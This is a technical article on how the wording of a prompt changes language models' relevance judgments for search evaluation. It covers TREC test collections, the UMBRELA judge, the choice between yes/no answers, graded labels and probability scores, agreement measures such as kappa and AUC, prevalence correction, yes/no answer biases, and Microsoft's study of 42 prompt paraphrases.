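# How prompt wording changes language models' relevance judgments: yes/no answers, graded labels and probability scores

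## What a relevance judgment is and how a language model gives one

A relevance judgment is a decision on whether, or how far, a document meets the need behind a search query. Search engineers need many of these judgments to tell whether a new ranking method beats the old one. People made them for decades, but since about 2023 language models have taken over a large part of the work, and rewording the question can change a model's answer. Two common claims are that forcing a yes/no answer lets too many irrelevant documents through, and that grades and scores based on the model's probabilities change less than yes/no answers when the question is reworded. Checking either claim requires some vocabulary from search evaluation and a rough idea of how a model produces an answer.

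### Test collections and TREC

Researchers compare search systems on a test collection: a fixed set of documents, a set of queries, and a record of which documents are relevant to which queries. The best-known collections come from the Text REtrieval Conference (TREC), a yearly evaluation series. It began in 1992 under the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency, and the Department of Defense, according to NIST's *About TREC*. NIST supplies documents and questions. Participating groups run their own systems and send back the top-ranked documents, and NIST merges these lists into a pool for human assessors to judge. The assessors are usually contractors "with a strong background in analysis", according to NIST's *TREC Lingo*.

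Pooling is used because assessors can't read every passage for every query. *Overview of the TREC 2019 deep learning track* (Craswell, Mitra and colleagues, 2020) describes a passage-search task with 8.8 million passages and 43 judged queries, or about 380 million possible pairs. *Overview of the TREC 2020 deep learning track* (2021) reports that assessors labelled 9,260 of them, which is about one in 41,000. Evaluators normally treat unlabelled pairs as not relevant. The justification given in slides from CLEF, a European evaluation series, is that deep pools from diverse search engines are "essentially complete".

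### One passage, three formats

The track's assessors graded passages on a four-point scale. Grade 0 means the passage has nothing to do with the query. Grade 1 means it seems related but does not answer the query. Grade 2 means it has some answer, though the answer may be unclear or buried among other material. Grade 3 means it is dedicated to the query and contains the exact answer.

*UMBRELA* (Upadhyay, Pradeep and colleagues, 2024), the paper describing an open-source relevance judge of the same name, gives a real example from the 2019 collection. The query is "what is the daily life of thai people". The passage explains the colours and proportions of the Thai flag and mentions in passing that Buddhism is the country's main religion.

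A judge, meaning a language model together with its prompt, can label this pair in three formats: a yes/no answer, a graded label or a probability score. In the yes/no format, no seems the better answer because the passage doesn't describe anyone's day. In the graded format, which runs from 0 to 3, 0 is defensible, but so is 1, because the query and the passage are both about Thailand. The human assessor gave the passage a 3. OpenAI's GPT-4o gave it a 0, and Upadhyay and colleagues agreed with the model's label. Researchers check judges against trusted human labels, called "gold labels", but the flag passage shows that some of these labels are odd.

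In the pairwise format, the judge sees two passages and picks the more relevant one. The flag passage should lose to an imagined passage about a Bangkok family's working week. It should beat one about the flag of Norway, but it would still be useless to the searcher. A pairwise choice therefore ranks the two passages without showing whether either is relevant.

When a model compares two passages, it may favour whichever comes first. Arabzadeh and Clarke (2025), in *A Human-AI Comparative Analysis of Prompt Sensitivity in LLM-Based Relevance Judgment*, tested all three formats and presented every pair twice with the order swapped, counting contradictory choices as ties. Comparing every pair also takes many judgments, since 100 passages make 4,950 pairs, or 9,900 comparisons if each pair is shown in both orders. The format can still work well for ranking. *Large Language Models are Effective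 Text Rankers with Pairwise Ranking Prompting* (2023), from Google Research, reports that a model with 20 billion parameters, choosing between pairs, ranked passages about as well as the best earlier method, which used the much larger GPT-4.

### The written answer and the probabilities behind it

A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1, selects a token, appends it to the text and repeats the process. Relevance experiments often set the temperature, which controls how random the selection is, to zero, so that the model always selects the most likely token.

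Zhuang, Qin and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Yes and No*, used a binary prompt that tells the model to output "Yes" or "No", then gives the query and the document, and ends with the word "Output" and a colon. Suppose that at the next step the model gives "Yes" a probability of 0.60 and "No" a probability of 0.20, with the last 0.20 spread over other ways to begin a reply. The written answer is "Yes". A probability score keeps more of what the model computed. Write s_yes and s_no for the log-likelihoods of the two answers, which are the natural logarithms of their probabilities (here −0.51 and −1.61). Then:

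P(yes) = exp(s_yes) / (exp(s_yes) + exp(s_no))

In the example this comes to 0.60 / 0.80 = 0.75. The formula drops the remaining 0.20 and rescales the probabilities of the two answers so that they add up to 1. The result depends only on the difference s_yes − s_no. A difference of zero gives 0.5, and each unit added to the difference multiplies the odds of yes by about 2.7.

A model writes "Yes" whether the probability of that answer is 0.51 or 0.99, so the written label hides this difference. Scoring with likelihoods also works for several relevance levels, with one log-likelihood for each. It requires access to the likelihoods, and Zhuang and colleagues caution that many commercial models do not provide it.

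A model's probability score is harder to interpret when the model reasons before it answers. *Re-Rankers as Relevance Judges* (Meng, Mo and colleagues, 2026) tested one family of models, monoT5, that answers "true" or "false" directly, and another, Rank1, that first writes out a chain of reasoning. Rank1's probability for "true" therefore depends on the reasoning it has just written. The probability may be close to 1 because that reasoning already points to "true", even if a second attempt would have led to "false".

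Asking a model to state its confidence is different from measuring P(yes). If the prompt adds "give your confidence from 0 to 100" and the model writes 85, it generated that number token by token, like the rest of its answer. The number isn't calculated from P(yes), which for the same passage might be 0.75 or 0.99.

### Checking a judge against gold labels

Suppose 100 passages have gold labels, 20 of them relevant, and a judge gives each one a yes or a no.

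| | Judge: yes | Judge: no | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gold label: relevant | 16 | 4 | 20 |
| Gold label: not relevant | 14 | 66 | 80 |

Of the 30 passages judged yes, 16 are relevant (true positives) and 14 are not (false positives). The false positive rate is 14 out of the 80 non-relevant passages, or 17.5%. The share of yes answers is 30 out of 100. Computing that share doesn't require gold labels, but a rise in it could mean either that the judge is finding more relevant passages or that it is making more mistakes.

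Cohen's kappa adjusts agreement for chance. In this example, the judge and the gold labels agree on 82 of 100 passages. Two labellers who said yes at random, one 30% of the time and the other 20%, would agree on 0.3 × 0.2 + 0.7 × 0.8 = 62% of them. Kappa divides the actual improvement over chance by the largest possible improvement, which gives (0.82 − 0.62) / (1 − 0.62) = 0.53. Human assessors also fall well short of 1, and Thomas, Spielman and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models can Accurately Predict Searcher Preferences*, used older TREC data to calculate a kappa of 0.52 between two groups of trained assessors.

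Turning a probability score into a yes or no requires a threshold. A passage with a score of 0.6 counts as relevant at a threshold of 0.5 but not at 0.7. Tuning the threshold also requires gold labels. Meng and colleagues picked the threshold that worked best on one year's TREC labels and applied it to another year's.

Two other measures apply to the scores themselves. AUC is the chance that a relevant passage scores above a non-relevant one. The table contains 20 × 80 = 1,600 such pairs, and if the relevant passage has the higher score in 1,440 of them, AUC is 0.90. Calibration is how closely the scores match observed frequencies. Of ten passages with a score of 0.9, about nine should be relevant, and if only six are, the scores are too high.

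A judge can rank passages well and still do badly when a threshold is applied to its scores. Halving every score leaves AUC at 0.90, because the order doesn't change. But a score of 0.9 becomes 0.45, and a threshold of 0.5 then rejects every passage in the collection. Zhuang and colleagues give the same caution about their own results, which concern only ranking.

### Cutting four grades into two

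Binary measures need binary gold labels, but TREC's assessors gave four grades, so the grades must be split into relevant and not relevant. For passages, grades 2 and 3 usually count as relevant and 0 and 1 as not relevant. *Overview of the TREC 2020 deep learning track* prescribes this split, and most later experiments on these collections use it, but it is not universal. *Overview of the TREC 2021 deep learning track* (2025) notes that passages and whole documents are split differently, and Thomas and colleagues, who used a three-level scale, merged the partly relevant documents with the highly relevant ones.

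The cutoff grade strongly affects how many passages count as relevant. In the 2019 passage collection, assessors gave 5,158 zeros, 1,601 ones, 1,804 twos and 697 threes. The usual cutoff counts twos and threes as relevant, which is 27% of the labelled passages, and including ones raises the share to 44%.

Those 1,601 passages at grade 1 are on topic but do not answer the query. A prompt that only asks whether a passage is relevant does not specify whether they count as relevant. If a judge said yes to all of them and got every other passage right, its false positive rate would be 1,601 out of 6,759, or 24%, entirely because of a difference over what "relevant" means. Any study that finds yes/no judges too generous has to account for this difference.

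Merging grades also raises measured agreement. On the 2019 passages, GPT-4o with the UMBRELA prompt reached a kappa of 0.36 over four grades and 0.50 over two. Confusing grades 2 and 3 no longer counts as a disagreement after the merge, but confusing 1 and 2 still does.

### Language models as assessors, and UMBRELA

Cost and speed explain most of the shift to language models. Microsoft's Bing had been using them for most of its offline measurements since late 2022, according to Thomas and colleagues, who also tested how much simple paraphrases of the prompt change the labels. GPT-4 produced labels ten times as fast as typical crowd workers, at a twentieth of the cost. It also matched real searchers' preferences better. Its accuracy was 28% higher than the crowd workers', while that of Microsoft's own employees was 24% higher. These figures come from Microsoft and reflect its own contracts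 and its best prompt.

Microsoft had used an in-house version of GPT-4 and released no software. UMBRELA ("UMbrela is the Bing RELevance Assessor") is the open reproduction, and it first ran on GPT-4o. Its prompt repeats TREC's four grade definitions almost word for word. It then lists the steps for the model to follow: consider the intent of the search, measure how well the passage matches it, measure how trustworthy the passage is, and decide on a final score. The prompt ends with an instruction to give the score without any reasoning, so the model doesn't write the steps down, and any weighing happens inside the computation that produces the score.

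Across five years of TREC data, GPT-4o with this prompt matched the assessor's grade for roughly 75% of the passages at grade 0, 50% at grade 1, 30% at grade 2 and 45% at grade 3. Agreement was lowest at grade 2, the grade just above the cutoff.

Judges called UMBRELA can differ in both the model and the prompt wording. Farzi and Dietz (2025), in *Does UMBRELA Work on Other LLMs?*, ran the unchanged prompt on other models. On 2023 data, kappa over four grades was 0.31 for GPT-4o, 0.26 for DeepSeek V3 and 0.06 for FLAN-T5-large, a small model with 783 million parameters. In the original prompt, a passage needs "the exact answer" to get a 3, while in the TREC 2024 version "a partial or complete answer" is enough.

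That 2024 version was used in TREC's track on retrieval-augmented generation, where a model writes answers from documents that a search system finds. Upadhyay, Campos and colleagues (2024) report in *A Large-Scale Study of Relevance Assessments with Large Language Models* that UMBRELA labelled the pools for all 301 queries, while fully manual judging covered 27. Upadhyay, Thakur and colleagues (2026) report in *Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track* that a year later, assessors judged search results for 22 of 105 queries, and newer models, including GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, labelled results automatically on a scale from 0 to 4.

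Another 2025 track had planned for NIST's assessors to label the answers of many language models. *Overview of the TREC 2025 Million Large Language Models track* (2026) reports that GPT-5 did the labelling instead, with reference answers from NIST for 37 questions. According to the *Call for Track Proposals for TREC 2027* (2026), NIST wants every track proposed for 2027 to plan its relevance assessment without relying on NIST's resources.

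UMBRELA was less strict than the human assessors on the 27 queries judged by hand in 2024. Of an average of 332 passages per query, the assessors gave about 84 a grade of 2 or 3, and UMBRELA gave about 110 one of those grades. UMBRELA's prompt asked for graded labels, so a forced yes or no cannot explain the gap. Upadhyay and colleagues attribute part of it to inferences that a human reader would find unwarranted, and they suggest that a better prompt might change the model's behaviour.

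## How a change of wording becomes more yes answers

Rewording a prompt can make a model answer yes much more often without changing how it ranks the documents. A calculation with invented numbers shows how this happens and which measures change with the wording.

### Adding a constant to every document

The difference s_yes − s_no in the probability formula is the log-odds of yes, which is positive when yes is more probable than no and negative when it is less probable. In a hypothetical set of 1,000 documents, 100 are relevant. Under the original wording, the log-odds in each group are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. The mean is 2 for the relevant documents and −1 for the non-relevant ones. The judge answers yes to every document with log-odds above 0.

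Now suppose that a new wording adds 0.5 to the log-odds of every document.

| Illustrative example | Original wording | New wording |
|---|---|---|
| Relevant documents judged yes | 98 | 99 |
| Non-relevant documents judged yes | 143 | 278 |
| Share of yes answers | 24% | 38% |
| Precision | 41% | 26% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.50 | 0.31 |
| AUC | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Average P(yes) | 0.36 | 0.45 |

False positives almost double, because many of the 900 non-relevant documents had log-odds just below 0. The original wording already found 98 of the 100 relevant documents, so the new one can find at most two more. Precision, the fraction of yes answers that are correct, therefore falls. AUC doesn't change, because the documents stay in the same order, so a researcher who measured only AUC would conclude that the rewording had no effect. Measuring only kappa would make the model look like a much worse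 judge.

If a borderline document's log-odds rise from −0.2 to 0.3, its label flips from no to yes, but its probability rises only from 0.45 to 0.57. Cases like this make it plausible that probability scores are steadier than labels.

Adding a constant to the log-odds has the same effect on labels as moving the threshold. In the toy example, the new wording with a threshold of 0.5 gives the same labels as the original wording with a threshold of 0.38. Raising the threshold to 0.62 under the new wording would undo the shift. *Evaluating and Recalibrating Probabilistic Classifiers from One-Bit Threshold Queries* (Plaud, Saillenfest and colleagues, 2026) uses this equivalence to test probabilities that users can't see. Some providers hide a model's probabilities but let users add a constant to the score of a chosen token. If the model can only give two answers and always picks the likelier one,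 a single call with the right constant shows whether the hidden probability is above a given threshold.

### Where the simple model stops holding

In this example, the average P(yes) rises by about 9 percentage points, while the share of yes answers rises by 14. The gap depends on how many documents have middling probabilities, and it disappears if the model's probabilities are all very close to 0 or 1. If every log-odds value in the example is multiplied by ten, including the shift, the labels stay the same, but the borderline document's log-odds now go from −2 to 3 and its probability rises from 0.12 to 0.95. The average probability then rises by about 14 points, as much as the share of yes answers.

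A real rewording may also change some documents' scores more than others. If one document rises from 0.4 to 0.6 while another rises from 0.1 to 0.9, their order reverses. If gains in the toy example instead average 0.5 with a standard deviation of 1, AUC drops from 0.98 to 0.93, and no single threshold can reverse that loss.

### Working back from the share of yes answers

The share of yes answers depends on the judge's error rates and on prevalence, which is the true share of relevant documents:

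share of yes = prevalence × true positive rate + (1 − prevalence) × false positive rate

The true positive rate is the fraction of relevant documents that the judge calls relevant. Under the original wording in the example, the formula gives 0.1 × 0.977 + 0.9 × 0.159 = 0.24. Solving for prevalence gives the correction:

prevalence = (share of yes − false positive rate) / (true positive rate − false positive rate)

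Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction in 1978. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) apply it to language models that mark answers as correct or incorrect in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*. They show that the raw share of yes answers is too high when prevalence is low and too low when prevalence is high. The change happens at a prevalence equal to the false positive rate divided by the sum of the false positive rate and the false negative rate (the fraction of relevant items that the judge rejects). In the toy example this prevalence is 87%, so the judge would overstate the number of relevant documents in almost any realistic collection, even without a careless prompt.

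The error can be large. Lee and colleagues simulate one judge with a true positive rate of 90% and a false positive rate of 30%. If such a judge answers yes for 30% of the items, the corrected prevalence is zero, because false positives alone would produce that many yes answers. Estimating the prevalence with a confidence interval 10 points wide would take about 200 human-labelled examples, however many items the judge labels.

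Both error rates must be measured under the same wording that produced the share of yes answers. Lee and colleagues assume this when they require the judge to behave the same way on the human-labelled examples and the new data. In the toy example, someone who measured the rates under the original wording and applied them to the new wording's 38% share of yes answers would estimate a prevalence of 27%, when the true figure is 10%.

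The documents must be similar too. *Judging the Judges* (2025) describes LLMJudge, a challenge for relevance judges built on TREC's 2023 passages. Its test set has 2,005 labels at grade 0 and 1,233 at grade 1, so grade 1 makes up 38% of the non-relevant passages, against 24% in TREC's 2019 collection. A judge that said yes to 60% of grade 1 passages and 5% of grade 0 passages would have a false positive rate of 18% on the 2019 collection and 26% on the LLMJudge test set, with the same model and prompt. For this reason, *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026), a paper on content moderation, recommends drawing the validation examples by the same sampling method as the data.

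*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that correcting a judge's results with error rates taken from elsewhere can make an estimate worse. The judge, Mistral Large, marked two smaller models' answers to biology questions. Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B, but it appeared 12.7 points less accurate before correction and 33 points less accurate after a correction that used one set of error rates for both models. This happened partly because the judge's true and false positive rates on Gemma's answers were only 0.09 apart. The correction divides by this gap, so a small gap magnifies every error. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) requires the true positive rate to exceed the false positive rate before the formula is used, but Fiedler's example meets that condition and the correction still made the estimate worse.

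### "Related" is a different question from "answers the query"

A vague criterion is the most obvious reason for extra yes answers. *Identifying Key Terms in Prompts for Relevance Evaluation with GPT Models* (Choi, 2024) tested 14 prompts with GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4 on passages from three years of TREC data. For three of the prompts, it gives full counts on the same 200 query–passage pairs from 2021, 60 of which human assessors had judged relevant.

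| What the prompt asks | Yes answers | False positives | Relevant passages found | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do the query and passage relate to the same topic? | 143 | 84 | 59 | 0.275 |
| Does the passage provide an answer to the query? | 67 | 24 | 43 | 0.528 |
| Does the passage correctly answer the query? | 58 | 20 | 38 | 0.495 |

Choi doesn't name the model that produced these counts, but its best and worst prompts are the same as GPT-4's. The model's false positive rate is 60% with the topic prompt and 17% with the prompt about providing an answer. It misses only one relevant passage with the topic prompt and 17 with the answer prompt.

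A constant shift fits these counts fairly well. Fitting the toy model's normal curves to them shows that changing the prompt from "provides an answer" to "same topic" raises the non-relevant passages by about 1.2 and the relevant ones by about 1.6. The second figure is imprecise because it depends on a single missed passage. Correcting one prompt's yes answers with another prompt's error rates can fail badly. Applying the answer prompt's error rates to the topic prompt's yes answers would give an estimate that nearly 100% of the passages were relevant, when the assessors had accepted 30%.

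Not all 84 false positives are model errors. Choi counted grade 1 passages as non-relevant, but they are on topic, so "yes" is the right answer to this prompt. Because the topic prompt changes the criterion, the result doesn't measure prompt sensitivity alone.

Two of Choi's other prompts come closer to a pure rewording: "Indicate if the passage is relevant for the query" and "In the context of the query, is the passage relevant?" GPT-4's average kappa over the three years was 0.396 with the first and 0.424 with the second, a difference smaller than the variation between years. With the topic prompt, it was 0.209.

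Worked examples reduced the problem. When Choi added four labelled query–passage pairs to the topic prompt, GPT-4's average kappa rose from 0.209 to 0.408, and the gap between the five best and five worst prompts shrank from 0.10 to 0.04. One example paired a query about opening an account online with an on-topic passage about transferring money between Wells Fargo accounts, labelled "No". A model can infer from this example that being on topic isn't enough for a "Yes".

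Newer prompts also include wording meant to draw this line. The prompt in *Can Programs Replace LLM Judges?* (2026) reserves grade 1 for passages about the query's specific subject and states that many passages on the query's general topic received a 0. It also gives the share of each grade in past TREC pools, from 64% for grade 0 to 6% for grade 3. In the toy model, stating these shares could lower the log-odds of a high grade for every passage, while the narrower definition should mostly affect passages that are loosely on topic.

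Graded labels don't remove the ambiguity. *Criteria-Based LLM Relevance Judgments* (2025) splits the judgment into several criteria and produces a grade from 0 to 3. Of 4,412 labels, 1,009 differed from the human label by at least two grades, and 92.2% of those were too high. Many of the passages that the method graded 2 and people graded 0 were borderline cases that were on topic but lacked important details from the query.

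### Leaning towards yes or towards no

Even with a clear criterion, a model may favour one answer whatever the content. Studies of other tasks have found leanings in both directions.

*Beyond Consensus* (2025) found that models leaned strongly towards yes when checking feedback on 366 incorrect programs written by high-school students. They accepted more than 96% of the valid feedback but rejected less than 25% of the invalid feedback. The models' difficulty in telling the two apart explains only part of this. In the toy model, a judge with the same difficulty but no lean towards yes would be right about 70% of the time on each kind.

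Other experiments have found that models lean towards answering no. *Correcting Negative Bias in Large Language Models through Negative Attention Score Alignment* (2024) reports this lean on difficult reasoning problems turned into yes/no questions. In *Systematic Bias in Large Language Models*, Lu, Zhang and Wang (2025) had five models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3, answer as survey respondents. The models rated 210 statements about values from 0 to 10, and also answered yes or no to them. Ratings above the midpoint counted as support. The models supported the statements 74.5% of the time on the scale and 60.7% with yes/no answers, so forcing a yes/no answer does not always increase the share of positive answers.

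Lu and colleagues also fitted a regression in which the two-answer format shifts the log-odds of support by a constant, estimated at about −1.0 (95% interval −1.7 to −0.4). By that estimate, a model would support a statement it rated exactly at the midpoint of the scale only about 27% of the time. The regression assumes that the shift is the same for every statement and doesn't test whether this is true. Its log-odds come from how often the simulated respondents gave each answer, not from token probabilities.

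Braun (2025), in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, gave five models, from Llama-3.1-8B to GPT-4o, classification questions about legal texts. A neutral prompt offered two options, such as "Valid" and "Void", while another prompt asked whether a clause was valid, yes or no. In English, the models answered "no" 31% to 203% more often, depending on the model, than they chose the equivalent option in the neutral prompt. GPT-4o chose that option in 1,265 of 3,394 cases with the neutral prompt and answered "no" in 2,145 with the yes/no prompt. There was no clear pattern in German or Polish.

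Braun concludes that the models favour the word "no" regardless of its meaning, but the evidence is weaker than it looks. It comes from a prompt that asks whether the model disagrees that the clause is valid. A "no" to this prompt means "Valid", yet Braun compares the number of "no" answers with the number of "Void" answers to the neutral prompt. GPT-4o gave 2,129 "Valid" answers to the neutral prompt but only 1,476 "no" answers to this one, and the other four models' counts also fall. These results fit a lean away from "Valid" better than a preference for the word "no". The neutral prompt names "Valid" first, so a preference for whichever answer comes first could also explain part of the difference.

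None of these experiments tested relevance judgments, and their results disagree, so a lean towards yes or no in one task may not appear in another. Yu, Li and Zuccon (2026) report inflated relevance scores across several models in *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores*, so even if models generally lean towards no, they can still overrate relevance.

### Preferences for answer words, and blank inputs

A model may also be biased toward a particular answer token. If this bias adds a constant to the log-odds of "A" over "B", the model will produce more positive labels when A means relevant than when B does. Swapping the letters and averaging the two log-odds of relevance cancels the constant, provided it is the same in both prompts.

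Lu and colleagues ran this kind of check. The models supported 65.7% of the statements when 1 meant support and 0 meant opposition, and 58.7% when the digits were reversed. The average is 62.2%, still well below the 74.5% from the rating scale, so token preference can't explain most of the lean.

In their second task, which seems to show a much larger preference for "No", the models classified 213 news headlines as positive or negative. When "Yes" meant positive, 23.2% of the answers were positive, and when "No" meant positive, 59.3% were. This 36-point difference probably reflects both a preference for "No" and a change of criterion, because the question also changed from whether the headline was positive to whether it was negative. "No" is a sensible answer to both questions if the headline is neutral, although the instructions defined each answer.

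*A Multifaceted Analysis of Negative Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) tries to separate factual errors from a preference for the word "No" by putting the same question in yes/no and multiple-choice form. A model that answers "No" when asked whether 1 + 1 equals 2 might be wrong about the sum or just favour the word. That preference should show up more strongly in the yes/no form.

Contextual calibration estimates a prompt's lean toward yes or no by replacing the query and passage with a placeholder such as "N/A" and measuring the log-odds of yes. The evaluator then subtracts this value from the log-odds of every real pair. For relevance, however, the correct judgment of the placeholder is no, because "N/A" doesn't answer any query. A value of −1.2 might therefore reflect a correct judgment rather than a lean, and subtracting it would make yes more likely for every real pair.

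Comparing blank results across wordings avoids some of this difficulty. If the placeholder scores −1.2 with the original wording and −0.7 with the new one, the estimated shift is 0.5, which the evaluator can subtract from the new scores. This estimate is only useful if real documents' scores shift by about as much as the placeholder's. Subtracting the same amount from every score also can't restore the documents' original order if the new wording has changed it.

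### What happens inside the model

In an interpretability study, *How do Large Language Models Understand Relevance?*, Liu, Mao and Wen (2025) traced which parts of Llama-3.1-8B produce its relevance judgments. Llama-3.1-8B is a small open model that processes text in 32 successive layers. They ran it once with a relevant passage and once with a non-relevant one, then repeated the second run with one component's output copied from the first. If this moved the difference s_yes − s_no towards its value for the relevant passage, that component mattered to the judgment.

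Across 100 queries, the early layers mattered most at the words of the passage and the query, and the middle layers at the words of the instruction. From about layer 15, the effect moved to the last token, where the model produces its answer. Two attention heads, components that carry information between tokens, had by far the largest effects there. One of them, in the final layer, directly raised the score of "yes" or "no". When Liu and colleagues replaced the outputs of 80 important heads, out of 1,024, with average values, accuracy on a balanced test fell to chance. Doing the same to 80 random heads made no difference. They found similar stages in two other small models, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B.

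Liu and colleagues put the instruction after the query and the passage in their prompts. These models read from left to right, so rewording the instruction cannot change how they process the passage, only how they use what they have already computed about it. If the instruction comes first, its wording can also affect how the model reads the passage, which gives it more ways to change individual documents' scores by different amounts. This follows from the design of the models, as Liu and colleagues did not test rewordings.

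In *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Feldhus, Baeumel and colleagues (2026) studied changes of answer format in five open models with 7 to 27 billion parameters. Their tasks included grammar, sentiment and sentence similarity, but not relevance. They found that a shared set of components forms the judgment, and separate components then turn it into a rating or a yes/no answer. For grammar judgments in Gemma-3-12B, three of the 17 attention heads they analysed served both formats, nine only ratings and five only yes/no answers.

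In one example from Feldhus and colleagues, two sentences both describe a boy jumping into a lake. Gemma-3-12B rated their similarity as 3 out of 5 but answered "No" when asked whether they were similar. Feldhus and colleagues treat this as an inconsistency caused by the output stage. The model's cutoff for "similar" could also be above 3, since 3 is the middle of the scale and isn't defined as similar.

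They also paraphrased the instructions and traced the components again. The new set overlapped with the original about as much as sets traced from two halves of the same data did, and only renaming the labels of the prompt's fields reduced the overlap noticeably. These models, at least, therefore seem to use the same components when the instructions are paraphrased. The answer can still change, because the same components can produce log-odds of −0.2 under one wording and 0.3 under another.

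## Microsoft's test of 42 paraphrases of one prompt

An early Microsoft study, released in 2023 and published in 2024, showed that wording had a large effect on relevance judgments. Thomas and colleagues first switched whole parts of a prompt on and off. They then kept the parts fixed and changed only the phrasing, and Cohen's kappa ranged from 0.50 to 0.72.

Thomas and colleagues sampled 3,000 query–document pairs from TREC-Robust, a 2004 collection built around queries that earlier search systems had handled badly. TREC's assessors had judged about two-thirds of the pairs relevant. Each query has a description of what the searcher had in mind and a narrative that gives criteria for relevance. With every prompt, an in-house version of GPT-4 at temperature zero graded each document 0, 1 or 2 rather than answering yes or no. Many of the older human labels had only two levels, so they merged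 grades 1 and 2 before computing kappa.

### Thirty-two templates

Five optional features, each on or off, make 32 templates. The last column shows how much each feature changed kappa on average.

| Feature | What it adds to the prompt | Change in kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Aspects | Separate scores for match with the searcher's intent and for trustworthiness, then an overall score | +0.21 |
| Narrative | TREC's criteria for this query | +0.06 |
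| Description | What the searcher was looking for | +0.01 |
| Role | "You are a search quality rater" | −0.04 |
| Several judges | A statement that five raters scored the page, and a request for all their scores | −0.13 |

Kappa ranged from 0.20 for the template with a role and several judges to 0.64 for the template with a description, a narrative and aspects. No template without aspects scored above 0.38. Templates with aspects have the model write two partial scores before the overall one, so the overall score can depend on them. Thomas and colleagues suspect that this step-by-step labelling helps more than the particular aspects they chose.

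Smaller models may not benefit from scoring aspects separately. Fitte-Rey, Amrouche and Deveaud (2025), in *Augmented Relevance Datasets with Fine-Tuned Small LLMs*, tried aspect scoring at the search engine Qwant with three open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. The team dropped the idea because the models often left out one of the scores or gave the same final score every time. Asking the same models to reason in ordinary prose helped a little, raising kappa from 0.25 to 0.29 for Gemma 2 9B and from 0.22 to 0.25 for Llama 3.1 8B.

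The small effect of the description and narrative may not carry over to other models either. Keller, Fröbe and colleagues (2026), in *Formalized Information Needs Improve Large-Language-Model Relevance Judgments*, used the open model gpt-oss-120b on the same collection. Its kappa over three grades was 0.56 with TREC's descriptions and narratives, but 0.31 with substitutes that a model had written from the query alone. The human-written text evidently contained information about the assessors' criteria that gpt-oss-120b couldn't infer from the query.

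The damage from simulating several judges may come partly from the frequency penalty. Alaofi, Scholer and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs can be Fooled into Labelling a Document as Relevant*, copied the Microsoft study's settings, which included a frequency penalty of 0.5. This penalty makes a token less likely each time the model has already written it, so it discourages the simulated judges from giving the same score. Thomas and colleagues write that combining a role with several judges improves kappa, but in their own table that pair has the lowest kappa.

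### Different cut-offs or a different order?

AUC ranged from 0.64 to 0.85 over the same templates. This spread is much smaller than kappa's in absolute terms, but random guessing scores 0.5 on AUC and 0 on kappa, so both spreads cover a little over 0.4 of the distance from chance to a perfect score.

A shift in the cut-off could contribute to this spread in AUC even if the templates left the order of the documents unchanged, because the scores were coarse. With fine-grained scores, such a shift would not affect AUC. But the 16 templates without several judges allowed only three scores, and averaging five raters' scores in the other 16 allowed only 11. Many pairs of documents therefore tie, and moving the cut-off changes which pairs do. In the toy example, AUC computed from the yes/no labels falls from 0.91 to 0.84 under the new wording, even though the log-odds keep the documents in the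 same order.

The published figures allow a rough estimate of how strict each template was, because kappa, the rate of disagreement and the share of documents the assessors marked relevant together determine how many documents the judge accepted.

| Optional features | Kappa | AUC | Judged relevant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role, several judges | 0.20 | 0.64 | about 16% |
| Several judges | 0.22 | 0.65 | about 23% |
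| None | 0.38 | 0.73 | about 35% |
| Aspects, several judges | 0.42 | 0.80 | about 40% |
| Aspects | 0.60 | 0.82 | about 57% |
| Description, narrative, aspects | 0.64 | 0.85 | 56% (reported) |

Rounding could move these estimates by several points. The method also fails for the template with all five features, where it implies that the judge accepted nearly everything, which is inconsistent with an AUC of 0.77.

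The assessors accepted 67% of the documents, so all six of these templates were too strict, and the ones with the lowest kappa were the strictest. Adding several judges to the aspects template lowered kappa by 0.18 but AUC by only 0.02, which looks mostly like a shift in the cut-off. But averaging five scores also breaks ties, which could have kept AUC from falling further. Strictness seems to explain a good part of the spread in kappa, but the data can't rule out that the wording also changed how the documents were ranked.

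Thomas and colleagues give a full comparison with the assessors for the best template. The assessors agreed with 94% of the model's "relevant" judgments and 68% of its "not relevant" judgments, which works out to a true positive rate of about 79% and a false positive rate of about 10%. The model with this template underestimated the number of relevant documents because they were so common in the sample. With the same error rates in a collection where 10% of documents are relevant, it would label 17% as relevant and so overestimate the number.

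### Forty-two paraphrases

For the second experiment, Thomas and colleagues produced 42 paraphrases of the best template's grade definitions and list of steps. Everything else stayed the same, including the 3,000 pairs. The original had a kappa of 0.64, and the paraphrases' average kappas ranged from 0.50 to 0.72.

In an earlier study, people re-judged 120 documents from the same collection, TREC-Robust. Kappa was 0.24 to 0.52 for crowd workers and 0.58 for workers in a controlled laboratory. By this measure, GPT-4 was about as good as the better crowd workers when given the worst paraphrase, and clearly better than the laboratory group when given the best. Thomas and colleagues advise treating the result of any single prompt as one sample from a wider range.

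They print the original next to the paraphrase that reached 0.72. These are the central phrases for each grade:

| Grade | Original | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | "primarily about the topic, or contains vital information" | "mainly about the topic or has important information" |
| 1 | "would use any of the information" | "has some information for the report, but also other stuff" |
| 0 | "should never be shown for this query" | "nothing to do with the topic or the report" |

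The two versions of grade 2 mean nearly the same thing, but the prompts may differ on the boundary between 0 and 1, the only one that affects kappa here. The original tells the model to give a 0 to a page that is on topic but contains nothing usable for the report. Under the paraphrase, that page fits neither grade, because 0 is reserved for pages that have nothing to do with the topic and 1 requires some information. A model could reasonably choose 1, which would make the judge more lenient. Since the original was too strict on this sample, that could raise kappa even if the model understood the documents no better.

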